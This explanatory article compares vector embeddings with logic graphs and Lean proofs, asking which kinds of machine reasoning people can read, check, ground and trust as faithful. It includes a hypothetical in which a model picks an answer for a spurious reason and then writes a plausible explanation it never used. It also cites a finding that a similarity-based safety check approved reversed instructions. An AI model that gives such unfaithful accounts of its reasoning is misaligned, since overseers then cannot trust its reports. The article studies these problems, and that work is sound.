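# Vector embeddings and explicit logic graphs: which machine reasoning can people read and check?

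## Vectors, graphs and the language models that produce both

A vector embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, a text, an image or some other item. A logic graph is a network of statements whose links show which statements serve as premises for which others. A computer can work with either, but a person sees columns of decimals in the first and sentences joined by arrows in the second. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, compute entirely with vectors, but they can also write out facts and inferences as a graph in which every part is named. Researchers don't yet know how far such graphs let people read and check machine reasoning, or how much of the flexibility of vectors the graphs keep.

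A small case makes the question concrete. Suppose a company's files hold three facts:

- Acme supplies valve V7.
- Heater H2 contains valve V7.
- The manufacturer has recalled heater H2.

Researchers call a question multi-hop if answering it requires combining two or more facts. Suppose someone asks which supplier delivered a part of a recalled product. The answer is Acme, but the supply record doesn't mention the recall and the recall notice doesn't mention the supplier, so whoever answers has to connect them through the valve that Acme delivered. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, repeats a common example, which asks for the name of the mother of the singer of *Superstition*. The first hop leads to Stevie Wonder, and the second to his mother.

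### The case as vectors

An embedding model is a program that turns each item into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) of fixed length and places similar items near each other. That is the definition that Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, give for Google's model of that name, which handles images, audio and video as well as text. Each position in the list is a dimension. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity:

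cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors position by position and adding the results. ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For unit vectors, which have length 1, the denominator is 1, so the cosine equals the dot product. OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings* recommends cosine similarity and notes that the company's embeddings all have length 1.

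Now take a toy model with three dimensions and some made-up numbers. The question about the supplier becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0), the recall notice (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the supply record (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three are unit vectors, so:

- question and recall notice: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96
- question and supply record: 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.36

A dense retrieval program, which ranks texts by these scores, puts the recall notice first. This is reasonable because the question is about a recall, but the name Acme is in the other text. The score also does not explain the ranking. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that a similarity value can reflect shared meaning, relevance, looser relatedness or just word overlap, and that the number alone does not distinguish them.

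Real embeddings are much longer. *LDIR* (2025), a paper on more interpretable embeddings, puts the usual range at 768 to 4,096 dimensions, and OpenAI's two current models return 1,536 and 3,072 by default. The sample output in OpenAI's guide begins −0.0069, −0.0053, −0.000045, −0.0240, and nobody decided what the first of those numbers should measure. In the older "bag-of-words" method, by contrast, each position counts the occurrences of one particular word. Some researchers now build embeddings with named dimensions again. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026), for example, a sentence about a study of exercise and health becomes (1, 0, 1), the answers to "Is it about health?", "Is it about politics?" and "Does it describe research?". Ordinary embeddings have no such list of questions, and Oda and colleagues describe them as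 still difficult to interpret.

The numbers come from training. Most modern models follow a recipe that *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) summarises: take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, then train it further to pull the embeddings of matching texts together and push the others apart. This requires a quantity, the loss, that falls as the arrangement improves. In a simplified form, for a query q, a matching text p and a non-matching text n, it is

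loss = −log [ e^(cos(q,p)/τ) / ( e^(cos(q,p)/τ) + e^(cos(q,n)/τ) ) ]

where τ is a small constant that controls how much differences in similarity count. Put in the toy figures with τ = 0.1. If the training data list the recall notice as the right match for the question, the loss is about 0.0025 and there is almost nothing to correct. If they list the supply record as the right match, the loss is about 6, and training adjusts the model so that the supply record moves towards the question. Which texts end up close together therefore depends on which pairs the developers supplied as matches.

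EmbeddingGemma 2 uses a fuller version of this loss, with many non-matching texts at once. Its developers also trained it to reproduce the vectors of a larger Google model (distillation). They started from the weights of Gemma 4, a language model, and trained on about 2.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model outputs vectors of 768 numbers, which users can cut to 512, 256 or 128 when storage matters more than accuracy.

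### The case as a graph

Written as a graph, the files look like this:

```
(Acme,      supplies,    valve V7)
(heater H2, contains,    valve V7)
(heater H2, has status,  recalled)
```

Each line is a triple: a subject, a relation and an object. A set of triples is a knowledge graph, in which the subjects and objects are named nodes and the relations are named links between them. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains a standard for such graphs, the Resource Description Framework (RDF). Asserting a triple means claiming that the relation holds between the two things, and a graph claims all its asserted triples together, according to W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026). Direction matters, since (valve V7, contains, heater H2) would be a different claim and a false one. Valve V7 appears in two triples but is a single node, which connects Acme to the heater. W3C's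 *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) gives a similar example, in which Bob is interested in the Mona Lisa and Leonardo da Vinci created it, so following the shared node shows that Bob is interested in a painting by Leonardo.

RDF has limits that matter even in this small example. A triple relates two things, so RDF can express a relation among three or more only indirectly. "Acme delivered the valves for heater H2 in March" needs an extra node for the delivery, with its own links to the supplier, the heater and the month. The standard also does not define what most names refer to outside the graph. People have to arrange for themselves that "valve V7" refers to a particular type of valve in a particular warehouse.

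The three triples do not yet contain the answer. For that the graph needs a rule:

*If s supplies p, and h contains p, and h has status recalled, then s is implicated.*

The letters are variables. A program looks for values that make all three conditions match triples in the graph, finds Acme for s, valve V7 for p and heater H2 for h, and adds the conclusion. The rule uses the weak word "implicated" because the triples do not record whose valve went into the heater. If a second firm also supplied valve V7, the rule would implicate both.

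The derivation is itself a graph:

```
(Acme, supplies, valve V7) ─────────┐
                                    │
(heater H2, contains, valve V7) ────┼── recall rule ──> Acme is implicated
                                    │
(heater H2, has status, recalled) ──┘
```

This is a logic graph, which is easy to confuse with the knowledge graph it draws on. In the knowledge graph, valve V7 is a node and "contains" is a link. In the logic graph, the whole statement "heater H2 contains valve V7" is a node, and a link runs from a premise to a statement it supports. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also draws proofs with premises and intermediate results as nodes. One step may have several premises, as in this example and in the graphs of *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026). A DAG is a directed acyclic graph, in which no path of arrows leads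 back to its starting point. *DAG-Math* (2025) explains that derivations have this shape because every formula in a proof is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas, so no statement can end up supporting itself.

A graph of this kind also shows why the answer is Acme. Database researchers have formalized this kind of explanation for Datalog, a language of if-then rules like the one above. They draw the derivation as a tree, with the conclusion at the root and facts at the leaves. *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (2026) calls those facts the support of the conclusion. Acme's support consists of all three triples, and this derivation fails if any one of them is missing.

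Logic graphs in current systems include more information about each statement. *DATUM* (2026) describes a system for reasoning about places and directions that transcribes written reasoning into a list of typed statements. Each statement has an identifier, the exact words it came from and a list of the earlier statements it relies on. A separate program then checks the statements and looks for a path of valid ones from the inputs to the conclusion. If it finds no such path, the reasoning fails.

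### How a language model writes a graph

A language model cuts its input into tokens and looks up a vector for each. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In every layer an attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, a feed-forward step transforms the vector at each position separately, and the layer adds both results to what was there before. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write this as

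h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Δ_attention + Δ_feed-forward

where h_ℓ is the vector at one position after layer ℓ. Vectors that a network computes in this way while it processes an input are its hidden states. After the last layer the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. That gives each token a score, and a function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The last step is the same in the toy model of *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026), where a hidden state has only two numbers. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

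A triple is a short string of tokens, so the same loop can produce one. After reading the company's files, the model may give a high probability to an opening bracket, then to "Acme", then to a comma and "supplies", until the triple is complete. The output is text that describes a graph, so another program has to parse it before any software can follow the graph's links or apply a rule to it.

Hidden states may have more structure than they appear to. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) studied seven language models whose internal vectors contain from 1,600 to 5,376 numbers. They trained a stand-in that uses an explicit formula to build each vector from words and their roles, such as "cats" as subject and "dogs" as object. When they replaced a network's own vectors with the stand-in's, the network's behaviour changed little.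 They could also edit a vector so that a model given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. This is good evidence that symbols and vectors are more alike than they look. It is less help to a reader, who can't interpret a vector this way without first proposing which words and roles to look for.

Models can also reason in plain words. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, such as "Heater H2 is under recall. It contains valve V7. Acme supplies valve V7. So the answer is Acme." *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning in two stages. The model produces a series of intermediate steps from the input, then produces the answer from the input and those steps. The reasoning is latent when the steps remain inside the model as hidden states. Li and colleagues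 consider latent reasoning faster and say it needs less computation, while they call written reasoning "directly observable and checkable". Anyone can read the four sentences about the heater, but they are harder to check than this description suggests, because ordinary prose has no fixed procedure for deciding whether one sentence follows from the others.

A solver, a program that derives conclusions from formal statements by fixed rules, supplies such a procedure. Given the three triples and the recall rule, it will return Acme every time. But it does not check whether its input is true. If the language model wrote "valve V1" instead of "valve V7" in the supply record, the solver would apply its rules correctly and find no supplier. A graph that people can read and a program can check may still misdescribe the heater (not grounded) or have played no part in producing the model's own answer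 (not faithful).

### From hand-written symbols to machine-written ones

Early artificial intelligence worked with explicit symbols that people had to write. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, argued for "common-sense programs" that would reason in the language of mathematical logic, and later projects such as CYC had experts enter general knowledge by hand on a large scale. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, name the difficulties that held the programme back: hardly any field has a complete formal description, few statements hold without exception, and logic is poorly suited to the mass of data from cameras and microphones. The recall rule has the same weakness, because it misses a valve that reached the factory inside a larger assembly until someone notices and writes another rule.

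Neural networks learn their vectors from data, so experts don't have to write symbols for them by hand. Over the past two decades, larger datasets, faster chips and new designs such as the transformer made these networks successful in vision, speech and then language, but their inner workings became largely opaque. Since about 2023, researchers have used language models to write the symbols that experts once wrote. In Logic-LM (2023), a language model translates a problem into logical formulas and a solver works out the answer. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry pairs a language model with a deduction engine to prove theorems in geometry. Such combinations are called neurosymbolic AI. Belle and Marcus, who have long favoured it, consider it the most promising route to trustworthy systems, though not sufficient on its own. d'Avila Garcez, also an advocate, adds that a neurosymbolic system must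 manipulate symbols by rule, so a language model does not qualify just because it takes in and puts out symbols. By that standard, a model that writes three triples about a heater has only produced text, and the system becomes neurosymbolic when a solver applies the recall rule to them.

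## What it means for reasoning to be readable, checkable, grounded and faithful

Researchers often use the single word "interpretable" for several different properties. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, surveyed work on explaining language software. They found that many authors ran together how convincing an explanation is and how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, and that most did not name the one they were evaluating. For comparing vectors with graphs, four properties matter:

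- Reasoning is readable if a person can say what each part of it states.
- It is checkable if a definite procedure, which a person or a program can carry out, decides whether each step follows from the steps before it.
- It is grounded if its symbols and premises correspond to the things they stand for, in the source or in the world.
- It is faithful if it produced the answer, so that changing the reasoning changes the answer accordingly.

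A reader can judge from the reasoning alone whether it is readable and whether its steps hold. To find out whether it is grounded, the reader has to look at the files or open the heater. To find out whether it is faithful, they have to experiment on the system that gave the answer.

Grounding comes in degrees, since a graph with 990 correct triples out of 1,000 is better grounded than one with 600. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness does too. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it will be wrong for some inputs. They prefer to measure how well it holds for a particular task or kind of input rather than call it faithful or unfaithful.

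### An explanation written after the answer

Suppose a model picks Acme because Acme's name appears most often in the company's files. A user asks why, and the model writes that the manufacturer has recalled heater H2, that H2 contains valve V7 and that Acme supplies V7. All three statements are true and the conclusion follows from them, but the explanation is not faithful because the model did not use those facts to choose Acme. The user could discover this by replacing Acme with another firm, Bolt, in the supply record. A model that relied on the record would switch to Bolt, while this one would still answer Acme.

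Writing the steps before the answer does not rule this out. Li and colleagues write their two stages as follows, with π for the model, x for the input, y for the steps and a for the answer:

y ~ π(· | x)

a ~ π(· | x, y)

The second line allows the answer to depend on the steps but does not require it to. If π(a | x, y) is the same for every y, the model would have answered Acme whatever steps it had written first.

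Careful reading can't establish that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because they could use the highlights to judge when to trust the answer, but the highlights would misrepresent how the system works. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats usefulness as a separate property from both plausibility and faithfulness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states that a real test has to be able to refute the explanation. Some explanation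 methods fail even a crude test of this kind, because their output stays the same when researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers.

A faithful explanation can also be wrong about the heater. If a model actually looks up the valve but misreads V7 as V1, an accurate account of its reasoning will include the mistake. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adopts a definition by the researcher Camburu that makes the same distinction between describing how a model decided and giving a correct argument for the answer.

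### Proofs too long to read

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical proofs. Its kernel, which checks the proofs, accepts one only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. In 2026 an internal Anthropic model used Lean to write out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published the first valid proof in 1995. Wiles's proof ran to about 129 pages and took months to verify, and his 1993 version contained an error (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*).

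The Lean version took 11 days and has more than 13.4 million lines. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard reports that he compiled it on a machine with 96 processor cores and that it checks out. A person reading one line every five seconds for eight hours a day would need more than six years to finish it. Buzzard, who is formalizing a newer proof himself, still plans to produce a document that lets people explore the argument.

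The Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is only a few lines long and easy to read. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) had AI agents compare selected parts of the proof with the papers it follows. The broad strategy was the same, but some intermediate results covered narrower cases or used different definitions. None of the differences Asher investigated revealed a mathematical error.

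In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, and about 45% of them came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts. For the others, readers can study the finished proof but not how the model arrived at it. A valid proof establishes its theorem however it was found, but the missing record would matter to someone who wanted to predict how the model will tackle its next problem.

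A month before the release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Traditionally, a solution began a long process of talks and simplifications that ideally ended in a textbook account students could follow. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues that machine-checked proofs add to what mathematicians can build on, since they already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested.

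Nguyen is right that a checked proof is enough to build on, but the medalists want more than readability. A patient Lean expert could say what each line of the Fermat proof states and still not see why the theorem is true.

### Valid steps from a false premise

Now suppose a language model misreads the parts list and writes that heater H2 contains valve V9, which Bolt supplies:

```
(Bolt,      supplies,    valve V9)   true
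(heater H2, contains,    valve V9)   false: it contains V7
(heater H2, has status,  recalled)   true

recall rule ──> Bolt is implicated
```

The solver applies the recall rule correctly but implicates the wrong firm. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. The solver establishes only that this argument is valid. To find the error, someone would have to compare the "contains" triple with the parts list. If the parts list is out of date, a triple that matches it is grounded in the source but can still be wrong about the heater.

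A correct fact may be neither readable nor checkable as reasoning. The triple (n4471, r12, n0093) might accurately record that H2 contains V7, but nobody can read it without a key to the codes. It is also a single fact, so there is no inference to check.

In mathematics the corresponding problem is a formal statement that doesn't match the intended one. Xena gives this example:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
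```

It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof. Mistakes are harder to notice when the wrong statement can be proved. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* list some ways this can happen. For example, a theorem may have a condition that nothing can satisfy, so any conclusion follows, or it may prove less than the mathematician claims.

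For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. One paper's main theorem is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the paper's Lean code covers only a corollary.

Sometimes the statement being proved is hard to read. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Understanding the statement requires around 5,600 lines of definitions. In November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. He considered the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right.

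### A complete record of the hidden states

An engineer could save every hidden state that a model computes while producing an answer. If the model has 60 layers, processes 1,000 tokens and uses vectors of 5,376 numbers, the longest in the study by McCoy and colleagues, the record would contain about 320 million numbers (5,376 × 60 × 1,000).

This record is faithful by construction, since the model computes each vector from earlier ones and the answer from the last. It is also checkable in a narrow sense, because a program can rerun the network and confirm the arithmetic. But that check does not show that the files support the answer. It would succeed even if the model output Acme only because the name was frequent.

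A system can be faithful and more readable without writing its reasoning in prose. In *SCOPE* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a small language model chooses about six operations per problem from a fixed list. Other programs do the calculations and turn the chosen operations into a Lean proof. The model writes no reasoning text, but people can read its choices, which determine the proof.

### What a check covers

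A person who knows heaters might see at once that H2 could not hold a valve as large as V9. A solver could detect this only if someone had written down the sizes and a rule about them. But people get tired and can miss a small error in a long argument, and one error is enough to invalidate a proof. When Zhou and Li trained a model to write whole proofs directly, it predicted 96% of tokens correctly on held-out examples, yet none of its proofs for 218 test problems passed Lean. They explain the gap by noting that if a proof contains k numbers that must all be right, and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, the chance of a valid proof is at most pᵏ. With p = 0.8 and k = 15, that is about 3.5%.

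Even a program can approve a step that relies on something unproven. Lean users can write "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that the editor shows blue double check marks beside a theorem once the kernel accepts its proof, even if an earlier theorem it relies on still contains a "sorry". A separate command lists all the axioms a theorem depends on, which shows that a proof is missing.

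The manual recommends stronger precautions against proofs that may be deliberately misleading, among which it counts unreviewed AI-generated ones. Someone trustworthy writes the statement, and a tool named comparator builds the proof in isolation and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. The remaining risks are a bug that affects every checker used, or a mistake in the statement.

No such tool can find a fact that isn't recorded. Suppose Bolt also supplies valve V7 but the company has lost the record. The derivation that implicates Acme is still correct, but the conclusion that only Acme is implicated is wrong. That conclusion also requires the premise that the files list every supplier of the valve, which checking the steps of the derivation cannot establish.

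### Testing the answer instead of the reasoning

Sometimes the answer is so easy to test that nobody needs to inspect the reasoning. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials, which take n complex numbers to n complex numbers. It held that such a map always has an inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is a constant other than zero. In July 2026 Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, discussed a map in three dimensions, found with the AI model Fable, that disproves it. The determinant is −2 everywhere, but

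F(0, 0, −1/4) = F(1, −3/2, 13/2) = (−1/4, 0, 0)

Two different inputs give the same output, so the map has no inverse. Anyone can check this by substituting the two points into F. For example, the third coordinate of F is 2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃, which is 0 at the first point and 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 at the second.

Tao calls the verification "extremely quick", although the formula on its own looks like "a massive miracle". For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients must be zero, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Mathematicians later explained the example in geometric terms, which helps people understand the result, but the substitution had already settled the conjecture.

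Few answers are this easy to test. Leech and colleagues classify only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results as counterexamples. Most of the others are general proofs, where people have to check the argument itself. In the recall case, a technician could open the heater and read the maker's name on the valve, which would be better evidence than any derivation. But if the heaters are in thousands of homes, the company has to reason from its files.

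### The four properties in four forms

The table below separates properties that follow from how each form works, marked "by construction", from those that people must still establish by experiment or by comparison with a source. A logic program here means a set of facts and rules that a solver runs to get the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against taking any method's built-in interpretability on trust. Researchers had regarded attention weights, which control how much a model draws on each part of its input, as a built-in explanation until tests cast doubt on their faithfulness. The "by construction" entries therefore apply only under the stated conditions. In particular, a solver's derivation shows how the solver reached its result but not why a language model wrote those facts and rules.

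| | Raw embedding | Chain of thought | Knowledge graph | Executed logic program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | No | By construction, sentence by sentence | By construction if names are clear; experiment for large graphs | By construction if names are clear; experiment for large programs |
| Checkable | No inference steps to check | No fixed procedure; a person has to judge | Format only, until someone adds rules | By construction |
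| Grounded | Experiment: do nearby vectors belong to related items? | Comparison with the source | Comparison of each triple with the source | Comparison of facts and rules with the source |
| Faithful | By construction for a ranking computed from it | Experiment | By construction if a program computes the answer from the graph; otherwise experiment | By construction for the solver's result; experiment if a model then writes the final answer |

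## What similarity between vectors can and cannot express

Suppose a technician searches the company's files for "boilers taken back by the maker". The recall notice shares no important word with this, so a keyword search misses it. A query on the graph misses it too, because the graph has only the exact status "recalled". An embedding model will probably find the notice without a list of synonyms. Its scores are also graded, so a complaint about a faulty heater might score a little below the notice and an invoice for paint far below, whereas a triple is either in the graph or not.

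In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network to break search models' vectors into 32,768 features, only a few of which respond to any one word. One feature responded to "buy a Treasury bill", "can be bought" and "satisfied with your purchase". About a third of the features responded to particular words, and the rest responded to meanings or broad topics.

### What one score leaves out

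Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, because a · b = b · a. If an embedding model turns "Acme" and "valve V7" into vectors, the similarity of Acme to the valve equals that of the valve to Acme, so the score can't express which one supplies the other. The score also doesn't specify the relation, so Acme might make the valve or sell a rival one.

Embedding whole sentences helps, since "Acme supplies valve V7" contains both the relation and its direction. Sentence vectors retain some of this information. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) rebuilds sentence embeddings with a formula based on words and their roles, like that of McCoy and colleagues. The formula accounted for 96% of the variation in one model's vectors and 94% in another's, even for nouns in roles that it had never been fitted on. But we can't tell from a high percentage how far apart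 "the coach thanked the referee" and "the referee thanked the coach" lie. The formula could capture a small, regular difference that barely changes the cosine similarity.

In models that match images to text, a phrase's vector can contain a negation that has little effect on similarity scores. In *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), adding "not" to a phrase shifted its vector by 31% of the vector's length, in a fairly consistent direction. The shift pointed slightly towards images without the object, as it should, but its effect on the similarity score was tiny.

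Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a working safety check that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The check raised no alarm for any of 56 rewrites that broke the meaning. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left the similarity at 0.96. Weakening "must" to "should" and altering a quantity were among the kinds of change the check handled worst.

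Frias explains that people reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but replace most of the words when they paraphrase it. In the test sentences, a reversal shared about 72% of its words with the original and a full paraphrase about 6%. A score that follows wording will therefore rank the reversal as closer to the original than the paraphrase. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using a long sentence about research grants. The sentence and a copy with "very well" added had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and negating one of the two raised it to 0.98.

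Embeddings can represent negation. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words, the two best of nine encoder configurations separated them with scores of 0.79 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The configuration in the safety check stayed near chance. These tests were small, with 80 pairs in all, and run by a single author. Retraining on negated examples, as in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), may help. Simpler repairs did not work reliably on new texts. A check that also took word overlap into account reached 75% balanced accuracy on one set of test texts but only 53%, close to chance, on another set from a separate writing session.

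### The dimension theorem

A different limit concerns how many distinct answers a set of vectors can give. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider n documents, each with a unit vector v in d dimensions. A query is also a unit vector, u, and a search returns the k documents with the highest dot products. A query retrieves a set S with margin γ if every document in S scores at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. Suppose that for each of the C(n, k) possible sets of k documents, some query retrieves it with margin γ. Then

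d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

The proof shows that the queries need room:

1. Take two different sets, S and T. Some document i is in S but not in T, and some document j is in T but not in S.
2. The query for S scores i at least 2γ above j, and the query for T scores j at least 2γ above i. Adding the two inequalities gives (u_S − u_T) · (v_i − v_j) ≥ 4γ.
3. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, and the difference of two unit vectors is at most 2 long. So u_S and u_T are at least 2γ apart.
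4. Draw a ball of radius γ around every query. The balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ around the origin.
5. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power d. Hence C(n, k) × γᵈ ≤ (1 + γ)ᵈ, and taking logarithms gives the theorem.

For a million documents, k = 10 and γ = 0.1, there are about 2.8 × 10⁵³ possible sets of 10 documents. Dividing the natural logarithm of that number (123.05) by ln 11 (2.398) gives 51.3, so the vectors need at least 52 dimensions.

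That is few compared with the 768 dimensions EmbeddingGemma 2 returns. Weller and colleagues emphasize larger k, where their formula gives 425 dimensions for k = 100 and 3,296 for k = 1,000. These two figures are misleading. *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a large collection the gap in scores can't exceed about 1/√k, regardless of the number of dimensions. A margin of 0.1 means a gap of 0.2, which is possible only up to about k = 25. The theorem remains true for k = 100, but no vectors meet its condition.

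The margin also matters in the other direction. If any gap will do, however small, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents, as Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, point out from older results. One construction numbers the documents t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives each the vector (1, t, t², …, t²ᵏ). A query vector then holds the coefficients of a polynomial, and its dot product with a document is the polynomial's value at t. To retrieve documents 3 and 7, use

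p(t) = −((t − 3)² − ¼) × ((t − 7)² − ¼)

This polynomial is positive at 3 and 7 and negative at every other whole number. It has degree 4, so five dimensions are enough for any pair of whole numbers. Scaling the vectors to length 1 keeps the signs of the scores but shrinks the gaps between them.

A bound in Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, guarantees a margin of about 7 × 10⁻²¹ for 50,000 documents, which ordinary computer arithmetic would lose in rounding. The paper also shows that getting close to the best possible margin, roughly 1/(2√k), requires the number of dimensions to grow in proportion to k log(n/k), where n is the number of documents, and that this rate is enough. For a given k, making a collection a thousand times larger therefore adds only a fixed number of dimensions.

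Weller and colleagues also searched for such vectors by computer. They ignored language and directly adjusted the query and document vectors to make every pair of documents retrievable, adding documents until this failed. For 100 documents they needed more than 18 dimensions, though the theorem requires only 4. They extrapolated that 768 dimensions would fail beyond about 1.7 million documents and 4,096 beyond about 250 million. But these figures depend on the training loss. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which judges each query–document pair separately, and succeeded with far fewer dimensions.

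The theorem covers less than its use in arguments about search might suggest. It assumes that every set of k documents must be the answer to some query, though most of those sets are arbitrary collections that nobody will ask for. It also assumes that retrieval must be free of mistakes, and it applies only to systems with one vector per text. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't identify which combinations a given model will miss.

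### Who likes quokkas?

Weller and colleagues then built a dataset, LIMIT, to see whether real models have trouble with many combinations. It has 50,000 short profiles listing things a person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X". Each question has two correct profiles, always drawn from the same set of 46. That set has 1,035 possible pairs, and the questions use almost all of them.

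Single-vector models placed fewer than 20% of the correct profiles among their first hundred results (recall@100). Even when the collection was cut from 50,000 profiles to 46, the best model placed fewer than 60% of the correct profiles in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, read all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions at once and answered every question correctly. Reading every profile is harder with large collections. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), a language model that read up to 10,000 profiles, about 1.7 million tokens, did much better than dense retrieval but did not solve the task.

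Too few dimensions can't be the main reason the models fail on LIMIT. Each question has only two correct profiles, so five dimensions are enough in principle, and Weller and colleagues fitted the 46-profile version in 12. The models they tested have 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions.

Archish S and colleagues attribute the low scores to unfamiliar data. Real documents are seldom lists of 48 unrelated likes, and the similarity a model has learned may not match "contains this item". Weller and colleagues had tested this by training a model on similar questions, which raised recall@10 only to 2.8%. Archish S and colleagues raised recall from about 1% to about 40% with their own training, but recall on MS MARCO, a standard collection of web searches, fell by more than 40%.

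In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) separated the two possible causes. They fixed the document vectors, then calculated a good query vector for each question from the correct answers. These query vectors retrieved at least 95% of the correct documents on nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT. The difficulty was in training a model to produce such vectors from the words of a question. A Qwen3 embedding model learned LIMIT's training questions perfectly, but on new questions about the same 46 people it placed only 6.8% of the correct profiles in its top two. Wikum and colleagues concede that other training methods might do better. They also prove that for some artificial tasks, a small network could produce perfect query vectors, but a learner that can use only averages over its training data would need exponentially many steps to find that network.

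Giving each text several vectors helps much more. A multi-vector model keeps one vector per token and adds up the best match for each token of the query:

score(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

The word "quokkas" in the question can then match "quokkas" in the profile directly, without the other 47 likes diluting it. In the same experiment by Wikum and colleagues, a multi-vector model reached 99.8% on new questions. Archish S and colleagues explain why with a simplified calculation. If a profile lists ℓ items and each vector has d dimensions, the chance that an irrelevant profile outscores a relevant one shrinks roughly as e^(−d/ℓ) with single vectors and as e^(−d/log ℓ) with multiple vectors, leaving out constants. For 48 items, log ℓ is about 3.9. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) proves that for some tasks single vectors must be exponentially large, while multi-vectors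 of moderate size suffice.

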